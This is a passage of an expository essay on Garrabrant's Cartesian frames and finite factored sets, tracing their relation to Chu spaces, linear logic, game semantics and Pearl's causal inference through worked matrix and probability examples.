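# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets: what they add to Chu spaces and to causal graphs

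## The two frameworks and the question of what is new in them

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published two mathematical frameworks, Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are an agent's options, whose columns are the ways the rest of the world might be, and whose entries are the outcomes of each combination. Garrabrant uses it to describe what an agent could bring about. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with a way of splitting it into separate components. Garrabrant uses it to infer from statistics which of two variables comes first.

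Mathematicians already studied the kind of table that Cartesian frames use, under the name of Chu space. Finite factored sets address some of the same problems as causal graphs, the diagrams of variables and arrows with which the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer causes from data. Each framework may be new in some respects and old in others, so the question of how much Garrabrant added has several parts.

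### How the work appeared

MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Garrabrant joined with a doctorate in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. In *Finite Factored Sets*, MIRI's transcript of a talk from May 2021, Garrabrant said the research aimed to develop a theory of agents that are part of the environment they are optimizing.

The first post on Cartesian frames went up on the forum LessWrong on 22 October 2020. Garrabrant had by then worked on them for about a year, according to the event notice *Sunday October 25, 12:00PM (PT)*. In MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter*, Garrabrant described the work as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's", with a motivation like that of Marcus Hutter, who built a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. A post about time followed on 11 November, according to the archive of GreaterWrong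 (2020), a mirror of the forum. MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* reported by the end of the month that the sequence of posts was complete.

Finite factored sets came half a year later. Garrabrant presented them in May 2021 at a summit of category theorists and AI safety researchers, and gave a second talk, to LessWrong readers, on 23 May. The Topos Institute, which hosted the summit, describes it in *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021). Papers on both frameworks appeared that September. Garrabrant (2021) explained when announcing them that the paper on factored sets is nearly identical to the posts, whereas Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the Cartesian frames material for philosophers. Factored space models followed in December 2024. They restate finite factored set models, with a sample space that is a product of independent factors.

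### An agent without a fixed boundary

A standard model of an agent draws a boundary between the agent and its environment, with observations crossing inward and actions crossing outward. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that opened the sequence, Garrabrant objected that such models treat this boundary as basic and assume one way of dividing the world into variables. For real agents, the boundary is hard to place. A speaker's output, for example, could be the movement of the mouth or the words. A model that requires an exact boundary from the start will give different results depending on where it is drawn.

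Garrabrant's alternative needs less. It has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function of two arguments, which is a rule that takes one item from each set and returns a single result. Here the result is a possible world. When the sets are finite, anyone can write the function out as a matrix. In Garrabrant's example an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather does what it likes:

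| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The cells of the table correspond to the Cartesian product of the two sets, which is the set of all pairs with one member from each. Two options and two kinds of weather give four pairs. Here the four pairs lead to four different worlds, so the set of worlds is a copy of the product. But different pairs can lead to the same world. If we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born (Garrabrant has a similar example), both rows have the same entry in that column, and the six pairs lead to only five worlds. Most of the theory draws on the pattern of repeated entries.

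The table contains no body, sensor or clock. Garrabrant wanted to recover inputs, outputs and time from the pattern of entries, hoping that derived notions would tolerate approximation better than basic ones. Each frame still has an agent on one side and an environment on the other, but Garrabrant gave up the idea that one such division is the correct one. The same set of worlds can have a frame for a team, another for one member of the team, and another with agent and environment swapped.

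Another assumption throughout is that the agent can freely choose any row. Cartesian frames don't specify which row a rational agent would pick. The table is the normal form of a game, with worlds in place of payoffs. Garrabrant left the payoffs out on purpose, to study what an agent could do separately from what it will or should do.

### Time order without a given list of variables

Pearl's theory can infer the direction of causation from data that don't record when anything happened. Given several variables and the joint probabilities of their values, the pattern of dependence among them sometimes fits only graphs in which a particular arrow runs one way. In the May 2021 talk, Garrabrant called this the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) points out that someone has already decided how to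 divide the situation into variables before the inference starts, and that the results depend heavily on this decision. If the variables are badly chosen, the reasoning may be flawless and still be about the wrong things.

Doing without the list requires a definition of "variable" that refers only to the set of possibilities, and a partition provides one. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover the whole. Each part corresponds to one value of a variable, or to one answer to a question. For example, tossing two coins has four possible results, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 1 means heads. The question "How did the first coin land?" partitions this set into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. "How did the second coin land?" partitions it into {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and "Do the coins match?" partitions it into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. All three are equally valid partitions.

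A set of four elements has fifteen partitions, so an analyst who started with two variables now has fifteen, one of them trivial because it has only a single part. Many of these variables are determined by others. For example, the two coins together determine whether they match, and the first coin and the match together determine the second coin. The four results can therefore be written as a product in more than one way, such as first coin times second coin or first coin times match, and nothing in the set itself favours either.

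Probabilities can favour one pair of variables over the other. Two variables are independent if the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y), so that learning one doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose that the coins do not influence each other, that the first is fair, and that the second lands heads three times in four. The two coins are independent, so the result 11 has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The first coin and the match are not independent. A match has probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, so independence would require "first coin heads, and a match" to have probability 1/4, but that event is the result 11, which has probability 3/8. If the second coin were also fair, the first coin and the match would be independent. The two coins are therefore independent whatever their biases, while the independence of the first coin and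 the match depends on the second coin's bias. Much of both Pearl's theory and Garrabrant's depends on distinguishing independence that holds whatever the probabilities are from independence that holds only for particular ones.

Two variables are conditionally independent if they are independent once a third is known. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. Each toss has an even chance of heads, but the probability of two heads is 0.41 rather than the 0.25 that independence would give, because a head on the first toss makes it more likely that the coin is the one biased toward heads. Once you know which coin was drawn, the tosses are independent. For the coin biased toward heads, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In symbols, x and y are independent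 given z when P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z). Extra knowledge can also destroy independence. Tosses of two fair coins are independent, but once you learn that the results match, either result determines the other.

Garrabrant sees a problem with Pearl's approach when one analyzes all fifteen partitions together, because many of them are exact functions of others. According to Garrabrant, the early chapters of Pearl's *Causality* offer no way to infer time order among such variables, at least without data from interventions.

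This mattered to Garrabrant because his interest in time came from decision theory. An agent chooses an action because of its consequences, so the future seems to cause the past. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in the field, a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty according to what it expects you to choose, so your choice seems to come both before and after the filling. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant proposed splitting the choice into two variables. An abstract, coarse version comes before the box is filled, and the detailed physical choice comes after. This removes the loop, but the coarse version is an exact function of the detailed one, and Garrabrant says Pearl's method handles that kind of relation badly.

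### One overlap that Garrabrant acknowledged and one that is open to argument

There is no dispute over priority for Cartesian frames, because Garrabrant never claimed to have discovered the underlying structure. The opening post states that they "are exactly Chu spaces" and gives two reasons for the new name, a specific interpretation in terms of agency and the different mathematical questions that this interpretation emphasizes. Garrabrant adds that the operations for combining frames are close analogues of those in linear logic, a system in which premises are resources that get used up. The abstract of *Cartesian Frames* (2021), the version for philosophers, calls the framework novel but credits the mathematics to Chu spaces.

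The novelty of factored sets is harder to judge. The notice for the second talk, *This Sunday 12pm PT Scott Garrabrant on Finite Factored Sets*, described them as a proposed successor to Pearl's theory, and in the talk Garrabrant compared the two nearly item for item. A factored set takes the place of Pearl's graph, and a relation of "before" takes the place of a directed path from one node to another. Each theory also has a theorem that ties its structure to conditional independence. In the paper, however, Garrabrant stops discussing Pearl after the introduction and describes the approach as technically quite different from Pearl's.

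One can draw a factored set as a graph. Each factor becomes a node with no arrows into it, and an arrow runs from the factor to every variable whose value depends on it. The graph has two layers, and all its arrows are deterministic. A sceptic could therefore say that Garrabrant generalized Pearl's model, by allowing exact functions and more variables than sources of randomness, and that sets and factors are mostly new terminology. I do not think the drawing settles much on its own, because most of the important definitions concern what one does with the factors afterwards.

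In a podcast interview, Filan's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant said that determinism might even be a distraction from the disagreement, and that the larger difference is about whether variables are real. In a causal graph, it makes sense to ask whether Y responds to X or to an exact copy of X. Garrabrant considers the copy the same variable because it carries the same information, so for him the question has no content. He also admitted that he still has a graph in his head when he thinks through one of his own examples.

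Garrabrant told Filan that the comparison was with the second chapter of *Causality*, which deals with inference from passive observation. The comparison mostly leaves out Pearl's work on interventions, which is what many people use causal graphs for.

### Five things that can be new

A mathematical framework can be new in its objects, its theorems, its interpretation, the questions it raises, or the results other people obtain with it. It can be new in some of these ways but not others, so each needs a separate test.

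A mathematical object is new if no earlier definition is equivalent to it. Cartesian frames are not new by this test, as Garrabrant himself says. The evidence is thinner for factored sets. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where combinatorialists look up counts of this kind, had no entry for the number of ways to factorize a set of a given size, and he added one in April 2021. The missing entry suggests that few people had counted factorizations, but it is weak evidence that nobody had thought of them, because products of finite sets are so elementary.

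Theorems about Cartesian frames can be new even though Chu spaces are not. One candidate is Garrabrant's theorem that the agent of a Cartesian frame cannot control any fact it can observe, provided that the frame has at least one possible environment. One can check whether a theorem is new by translating it into the earlier vocabulary and looking there for the same theorem, or for a result that implies it in a line or two. For factored sets, the obvious place to look is Pearl's d-separation, the rule for reading conditional independence off a causal graph.

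It is harder to judge what an interpretation adds. Calling the rows of a matrix "options" does not change the matrix. It is an achievement only if nobody had read the matrix that way before and the reading leads to definitions that someone working with bare matrices would have had no reason to write down.

The frameworks can also prompt questions that people had little reason to ask before. A game in extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and who knows what, and the normal form flattens it into a table. Garrabrant describes much of the work on Cartesian frames as trying to recover the tree from the table. For factored sets, he asks whether the way one of two coins lands is independent of whether the coins match. Anybody could have asked that, but an analyst whose list of variables contains only the two coins would have little reason to.

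Work by others takes the longest to appear, and it counts only if it uses the definitions to prove or compute something. GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, a running list of posts on the subject, includes two by Matthias G. Mayer from late 2023 on measurable factor spaces. The first gives a counterexample, and the second, posted a month later, gives a version of Garrabrant's main theorem. In another post on the list, from March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asks what the equivalent for factored sets is of Pearl's "do" operator, which represents an intervention. A proposed successor to Pearl's framework would need a good answer to that question.

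## Chu spaces and their earlier reading as games

A Chu space over a set W consists of two sets, A and E, and a function that maps each a in A and e in E to an element a · e of W. When A and E are finite, this is a matrix with entries in W. The entries can be any elements of W in any arrangement, with or without repeats, which is partly why Chu spaces appear in many areas of mathematics. In a Cartesian frame, A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of environments, and W is the set of worlds.

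Garrabrant took the matrix, the maps between frames, the main notion of equivalence and the operations for combining frames from earlier mathematics, much of which grew out of work on vector spaces. Logicians then described the same matrices as games, almost thirty years before the first post on Cartesian frames.

### The definitions, worked through a small matrix

*Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, in weather that may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The entries show how much she likes each outcome. Rain slows the seaside road and hides the view, cloud only hides the view, and the highway is equally fast in all weather.

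| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Call this matrix C. To compare it with other matrices one needs a notion of a map between Chu spaces, which mathematicians call a morphism or Chu transform. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One of them, g, runs forward and sends each row of C to a row of D. The other, h, runs backward and sends each column of D to a column of C. Together they have to satisfy

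a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

Here a is a row of C and f is a column of D, so they don't meet in a cell of either matrix. But you can carry a forward to a row of D and look up its entry in column f, or carry f back to a column of C and look up its entry in row a. The condition is that the two entries are equal.

Suppose the driver discovers a country road that is worth 6 to her in any weather, and let D be the matrix C with the extra row 6, 6, 6. There is a morphism from C to D in which g sends each road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from D to C, because the condition would require g to send the country road to a row of C containing a 6, and C has no such row.

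Suppose that a reliable forecast rules out rain, and let D′ be D without the rain column. A morphism from D to D′ sends each road to itself, and sends the cloud and sun columns of D′ back to the same columns of D. This shows why the function on columns runs backward. A forward function would have to send rain to some column of D′, and none has the same entries.

You compose two morphisms by applying their forward functions in order and their backward functions in reverse order, so (g₁, h₁) ∘ (g₀, h₀) = (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁). Going from C to D and on to D′ gives a morphism that places the two old roads among the three and sends cloud and sun back to the original table. The required equation follows from applying the two morphisms' equations in turn: a · h₀(h₁(f)) equals g₀(a) ⋆ h₁(f), which equals the entry of D′ in row g₁(g₀(a)) and column f. Chu spaces over W therefore form a category, which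 is a collection of objects with maps that compose in this way.

The dual of C, written C*, is its transpose. The weathers become the rows and the roads become the columns:

| | Seaside | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 1 | 5 |
| **Cloud** | 5 | 5 |
| **Sun** | 7 | 5 |

Transposing twice gives back C. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D* to C*, so taking duals reverses all the arrows.

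The last definition concerns duplicates. Suppose that the table for C records only whether the driver arrives late:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | late | on time | on time |
| **Highway** | on time | on time | on time |

The columns for cloud and sun are now the same. A Chu space is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows and no duplicate columns, and merging the duplicates gives its biextensional collapse:

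| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | late | on time |
| **Highway** | on time | on time |

Two Chu spaces are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses match apart from their row and column labels. If only lateness matters, the country road duplicates the highway, so the table with two roads and the table with three are equivalent. With the original numbers, the tables are not equivalent because only one contains a 6.

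This relation can also be defined using only morphisms. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a glossary to the 2020 posts, defines two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) as homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Two Chu spaces are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions and each round trip is homotopic to the identity, the morphism that leaves everything where it is. In the lateness tables, a round trip from the table with three roads can send the country road to the highway without changing any entry. *Cartesian Frames* includes a proof that the two definitions agree.

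### What a morphism means for an agent

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post of the sequence, Garrabrant offers two ways to think about a morphism from C to D. One is as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game as if it were still playing its own. The other is as a comparison showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The driver gets stronger when she gains a road, and also when the forecast rules out rain.

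To justify the comparison, suppose C's agent has a row a whose entries all lie in a set S of worlds, so that choosing a guarantees S. Then choosing g(a) guarantees S in D, because every entry g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which lies in S. Garrabrant describes the morphism as a way for D's agent to steal C's strategy.

But as Garrabrant points out, "strength" here covers both having more options and facing less interference from the environment. These usually go together, but the collapsed lateness table, with two rows and two columns, and a table with a single cell, "on time", show an exception. A morphism from the single cell to the larger table sends the only row to the highway. The larger table has more options, one of which is as good as the single cell. A morphism also runs the other way and sends the only column to dry weather. In this direction, the single cell is the larger table plus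 a promise that it won't rain. Each agent is at least as strong as the other, but the tables are not equivalent, because the driver can arrive late only in the larger one. Garrabrant's own example has the same structure.

Being stronger also doesn't mean getting better outcomes. The country road is better than the highway in every weather, but no morphism sends the highway to the country road, because the condition requires equal entries, and 5 and 6 differ. The logician Valeria de Paiva studied close relatives of Chu spaces in which an inequality replaces the equation (de Paiva and Pratt 2006, *Preface*). With the driver's numbers, this would let a morphism send a row to one that is at least as good. Garrabrant deliberately left preferences out of the framework, so equality is the natural choice, but it makes morphisms scarce. Two large frames picked at random typically have none between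 them. He knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether one exists, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The dual can also be read in terms of an agent. If the columns represent what the agent is unsure about, transposing swaps its choices with its uncertainty, so the question "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" Garrabrant warns that this may be strange, because "possible" can mean something different for an agent than for an environment. The driver can choose the highway, for example, but the weather doesn't choose anything. The mathematics treats the two sides alike, and anyone interpreting it has to decide how seriously to take that symmetry.

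### From pairs of vector spaces to linear logic

Michael Barr, a category theorist at McGill University, spent a sabbatical in Zürich from 1975 looking for categories with a particular kind of duality, which he later called ∗-autonomous. Such a category has a way of multiplying two objects, an object that collects the maps between any two others, and a dual for every object, and taking the dual twice gives back the original. Barr recalls in *The Chu Construction* that when he began to draft a monograph on the subject, he had only about half a dozen examples, most of them difficult to construct.

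He found the idea he needed in textbooks on vector spaces. They often used pairs of spaces E and E′ with a rule that assigns a number to each choice of a vector from E and one from E′. Barr traces these pairs back to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945. Such a pair is in effect a huge matrix of numbers, with one row for each vector in E and one column for each vector in E′.

Barr wondered whether the pairs could form a ∗-autonomous category. He guessed what the first half of the product of two pairs should be, left the second half as an unknown, and solved for it with an equation that holds in any such category. This turned out to be the set of maps from one pair to the dual of the other. To Barr's amazement, the construction worked. The argument didn't depend on vector spaces, so the same construction gave an unlimited supply of examples. Checking the details was unpleasant, and Barr's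 student Po-Hsiang Chu did it as a master's project. Chu finished the thesis in 1978, and it became the appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph, *∗-Autonomous Categories*.

By Barr's account, almost everyone then forgot the construction, including Barr himself. Interest revived with linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Because a proof in this logic normally has to use each premise exactly once, "and" splits into two connectives, one for having both of two resources and one for being able to choose either. "Or" splits in a similar way.

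The categories Barr had been collecting are models of linear logic. Several people noticed this at about the same time, and Barr, Robert Seely, Martin Hyland and de Paiva spoke about it at a conference in Boulder in the summer of 1987. Barr brought Girard a copy of the monograph. Pratt's *The notion of Chu space* describes linear logic as the natural logic of Chu spaces and notes that Barr had the essence of its multiplicative part several years before Girard.

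Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than anyone to promote Chu spaces, a name he credits to an email from Barr. He aimed to represent as much of mathematics as possible as Chu spaces. For example, a topological space, which describes nearness without distances, becomes a matrix whose rows are the points of the space and whose columns are its open sets. An entry is 1 if the point belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. For a morphism between two such matrices, the equation requires that a point x lies in h(U) exactly when g(x) lies in U. So h(U) must be the set of all points that g sends into U, and this set must be open because the columns are the open sets. This makes g continuous by the textbook definition. *Chu are you*, an introduction for LessWrong readers, uses the same example.

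In 1993 Pratt extended this kind of result to all algebraic and relational structures. Groups, for instance, fit into Chu spaces over a set of eight elements, because group multiplication is a relation among three elements and 2³ = 8. By 1996 he had shown that Chu spaces can represent every small category, meaning every category whose objects and maps form a set. De Paiva and Pratt also record that in 1995 Pratt proposed Chu spaces as an answer to René Descartes's problem of how mind and body interact, with rows for the body, columns for the mind and the matrix for the interaction between them. They add that the topic may suit philosophers better than programmers. Pratt thus connected Chu spaces to Descartes before Garrabrant did, although the rows of Pratt's matrix are not the options of an agent.

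Biextensional equivalence has a long history too. *Chu are you* says that applications very commonly treat equivalent Chu spaces as the same. The restriction to matrices without duplicates is older than Chu spaces. According to Barr, the textbooks usually assumed that their pairs were non-singular, which means that only the zero vector gives zero with every vector on the other side. For vector spaces, this is the same as having no duplicates. If two vectors had identical rows, their difference would have a row of zeros, so it would be the zero vector and the two would be equal.

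### Sum, product and tensor

Garrabrant writes in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that that post and the next mostly cover "standard facts about Chu spaces" and how to interpret them as statements about agency. The symbols come from linear logic.

Give the driver another way to travel. She can take the train, which is worth 6 if it runs and 2 if there is a strike. As a Chu space T this has a single row, with the entries 6 and 2. The sum C ⊕ T puts the rows of both matrices into one list and pairs up their columns. Each row ignores the half of the column that belongs to the other matrix:

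| | Rain, runs | Rain, strike | Cloud, runs | Cloud, strike | Sun, runs | Sun, strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Train** | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In Garrabrant's reading, the agent of a sum can choose which of two games to play. His example is Rebecca, a chess player who could think about her opening or put her plate on the board and have lunch. One frame describes her playing chess and another describes her eating, and in their sum she can choose between the two. The environment needs a response to either choice, so each column of the sum is a pair, with one column from each frame.

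The product C & T works the other way round. The rows come in pairs and the columns go into one list:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Runs | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside; train** | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| **Highway; train** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Now the environment determines whether the driver will drive or take the train, so she needs a plan for each case. The same operation can produce an agent who responds to what she sees. Suppose it is raining in one frame and sunny in another, and in each the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. The product of the two frames has four rows, including "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if the sun shines".

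Transposing both matrices, taking their sum and transposing the result gives the product, so C & D = (C* ⊕ D*)*. The agent of the sum is the weakest one that is at least as strong as both original agents, and the agent of the product is the strongest one that is no stronger than either. These are the agent versions of the coproduct and the product in category theory.

The connection with linear logic is easier to see if you think of the agent as supplying a resource. An agent supplying the product C & D needs a plan for both C and D, because somebody else may pick between them. An agent supplying C ⊕ D chooses which one to supply and needs a plan only for that one.

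The tensor product, C ⊗ D, corresponds to supplying both at once. It is the most complicated of these operations, and the agent reading helps most with it. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post, explains it with a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke vote for or against a party, and a world is a complete record of the three votes. Jack's matrix has two rows for his vote and four columns for the ways Kate and Luke might vote. Kate's matrix has the same form, with columns for Jack and Luke.

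The matrix for a team of Jack and Kate should have four rows, one for each pair of votes. Its columns are the team's environments. Each must turn every vote b by Kate into an environment h(b) for Jack, and every vote a by Jack into an environment g(a) for Kate. Both descriptions must lead to the same world, so a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a). This is the condition for a morphism from Jack's matrix C to D*, the dual of Kate's matrix D. The tensor product of C and D therefore has the pairs from A × B as its rows, the morphisms from C to D* as its columns, and a · h(b) as its entries.

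In the example there are 16 functions g and 16 functions h, which makes 256 pairs. For the worlds to agree, h(b) must have Kate voting b, g(a) must have Jack voting a, and both must have Luke voting the same way. Since this has to hold for every combination of a and b, Luke's vote can't vary. Only two of the 256 pairs are therefore morphisms, one for each way that Luke might vote. The resulting four-by-two matrix is the transpose of Luke's matrix.

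Barr had found the same formula in the 1970s by solving for an unknown. Garrabrant added an explanation of why someone who wanted to describe teams would arrive at it. The explanation is good, but the team reading fits the formula less well in some cases. Suppose that the worlds record only whether the party takes place, and that the majority decides. Once duplicates are merged, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's matrices has six columns, though the real team faces only two environments. Of the four extra columns, one has no party even if Jack and Kate both vote for it, and one has a party even if both vote against it. In the other two, one of them decides alone, Jack in one column and Kate in the other. The six columns are all the rules by which two votes can decide whether the party takes place, provided that a vote in favour never counts against it. The tensor includes them all because the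 two frames no longer show how the votes combine, so it allows for every way in which each agent could fit into the other's environment. Garrabrant introduced another operation, the sub-tensor, to allow for teams with fewer environments.

The tensor also requires two agents who don't overlap. If Jack were teamed with himself, one row would have him voting both for and against the party. Each column's entry in that row would have to be a world where he does both. No such world exists, so the tensor has no columns.

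The two remaining operations are lollipop and par. The lollipop, C ⊸ D, has the morphisms from C to D as its rows and the pairs from A × F as its columns. Garrabrant thinks of it as D with a C-shaped hole in it, like a football team with one player missing, whose environment includes the missing player. Par is the dual of the tensor. Garrabrant found much less intuitive meaning in it and expected to use it rarely, because it becomes trivial as soon as anything outside both agents settles some fact about the world. Tensor and par are equally important in linear logic, but the agent reading makes good sense of tensor and very little of par, which suggests that Garrabrant was interpreting mathematics developed for other purposes.

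### Games before Cartesian frames

Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, described a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket", a function that assigns a value to each pair of strategy and co-strategy. Such a game is a Chu space. According to the abstract, these games provide a naive semantics for linear logic, giving mathematical meaning to its formulas, and also cover finite-dimensional vector spaces and topological spaces. De Paiva and Pratt call it the first paper to relate linear logic and games. They add that Lafont and Streicher proposed the name GAME for the category of Chu spaces, with a subscript for the set of entries.

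The idea that rows are one side's choices and columns are the other's was 29 years old when Garrabrant published his first post. Some of his readings of the operations follow from it almost immediately. If rows are strategies, then by definition a strategy for C ⊕ D is a strategy for one of the two games, and a strategy for C & D is a pair of strategies, one for each game. A reader who took Lafont and Streicher's vocabulary literally could have derived the example of Rebecca choosing between chess and lunch.

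Other parts of Garrabrant's interpretation follow less directly from the game reading. Co-strategies suggest an opponent, whereas Garrabrant's columns can stand for the agent's uncertainty about the world. His entries are possible worlds, so one can ask which facts hold in them and whether the agent can bring those facts about. Lafont and Streicher used games to interpret formulas and proofs, while Garrabrant wanted to describe what an agent can do.

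In economics, Vannucci's *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024), which extends his 2007 work, represents games as Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Such a Chu space is a relation that either holds or fails between each row and each column (nLab, *Chu spaces, simple examples*). Vannucci works with game forms, which contain the rules of a game without the players' preferences. Garrabrant also leaves preferences out, but his matrices are quite different from Vannucci's.

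Vannucci treats a strategic game form, in which each player picks a strategy and the picks together determine an outcome, by listing all the combinations of strategies as rows. The columns are the outcomes, and an entry is 1 if the combination produces that outcome. If we treat the weather as a second player, the driver's table becomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 5 | Outcome 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside, rain** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
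| **Seaside, cloud** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Seaside, sun** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Highway, rain** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Highway, cloud** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Highway, sun** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each cell of the Cartesian frame is now a row containing exactly one 1. The rows combine the driver's choice with the weather, and the columns are the outcomes. Transposing a Cartesian frame swaps the agent and the environment, whereas transposing Vannucci's matrix swaps combinations of strategies with outcomes, and the result doesn't represent anyone's point of view.

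The difference is clearest when you merge duplicates. Four of the six rows above are identical, so the collapse has three rows and three columns, with a single 1 in each. It doesn't show that the driver could guarantee outcome 5. A game in which she picked one of the three outcomes would have the same collapse, and so would a game in which the weather determined the outcome. Vannucci's encoding records who controls what in the row labels, which biextensional equivalence discards, whereas a Cartesian frame records it in the pattern of entries, which the equivalence preserves. Garrabrant could not have done his work with Vannucci's matrices, because he treats equivalent frames as the same.

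The morphisms also differ. Vannucci's morphisms can relate games with different sets of outcomes, because one of the two functions in each morphism maps outcomes to outcomes. A morphism between Cartesian frames keeps every world fixed.

Vannucci's other two encodings are no closer to Garrabrant's. For a coalitional game form, the rows are groups of players and each column is a list of sets of outcomes. The entry is 1 if the list contains exactly the sets that the group can guarantee, as given by its effectivity function. For an extensive game form, the rows are complete plays of the game and the columns are lotteries over outcomes. Here Vannucci starts from the tree of moves, whereas Garrabrant hoped to recover the tree from the table.

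The computer scientist Samson Abramsky used Chu spaces to model physical systems. The rows are the states of a system, the columns are yes-or-no questions an experimenter can ask of it, and the entries are the probabilities of a yes. This reading also gives the matrix two sides, but neither side is a set of options for an agent.

Vannucci mentions Lafont and Streicher, and the later work on linear logic by Andreas Blass and by Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan. He finds it somewhat curious that these logicians described Chu spaces in the language of two-player strategic games. Garrabrant compares a Cartesian frame with the normal form of a game in the opening post, but doesn't mention that anyone had described Chu spaces as games before. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* refers readers to Pratt's guide to papers on Chu spaces and to the nLab wiki, and *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian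 Frames* refers them to nLab. The main text of *Cartesian Frames*, the 2021 paper, refers to Pratt's guide for the mathematics, and an appendix note credits Barr's monograph. Neither the three posts nor the main text of the paper cites Lafont and Streicher, Vannucci, Blass or Abramsky.

I see no reason to suspect borrowing without credit. Garrabrant disclaimed credit for the mathematics from the start, and most people would think of normal-form games on seeing a matrix of choices. But the omission matters because part of the interpretation, the matrix as a combination of two sides' choices, was already in print. Garrabrant's stronger claim to novelty therefore rests on the definitions he built on this reading, above all those of what an agent can control and observe.

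## What an agent can control and observe

Garrabrant defines control and observation as relations between an agent and a set of worlds. Each set represents the fact that holds in exactly those worlds. For example, "the agent carries an umbrella" is the set of all worlds in which it carries one. The definitions use only the entries of the matrix, so they apply to any Chu space if its rows are interpreted as an agent's options.

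### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a Cartesian frame over W. A set S of worlds is ensurable if some option leads into S in every environment. It is preventable if some option leads outside S in every environment, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. In symbols:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that a · e ∈ S for all e in E}
- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that a · e ∉ S for all e in E}
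- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

So S is controllable when one row of the matrix lies wholly inside S and another lies wholly outside it. In the umbrella example, the agent decides without knowing the weather. Write u or n for umbrella or no umbrella, and r or s for rain or sun:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

The four worlds have 16 subsets. Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames*, from a talk in October 2020, list all the agent's powers in this example. Seven sets are ensurable: the two rows {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, the four sets of three worlds, and W itself. Only the two rows are controllable. The agent can ensure {ur, us, nr}, "it rains or I have an umbrella", by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent this set, because that would require a row containing only ns.

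If an agent can ensure a fact, it can ensure everything that follows from that fact, because a row inside S also lies inside any set that contains S. So Garrabrant doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the mouth movements or the words. A speaker who can ensure the movements can also ensure the words, if the words follow from the movements in every environment. Controllable sets don't have this property. The set {ur, us} is controllable, but the larger set {ur, us, nr} is not.

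Now let the agent see the weather before deciding. It gains two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **Umbrella only if the sun shines** | nr | us |

Nine sets are now ensurable, and the four rows are all controllable. One of the new controllable sets is {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant declines to treat the first two rows as the real actions and the other two as policies built out of them. One could equally start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and treat always carrying an umbrella as the complicated policy, just as two coin tosses can be described by the first coin and whether the two coins match.

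### Observation as a supply of conditional plans

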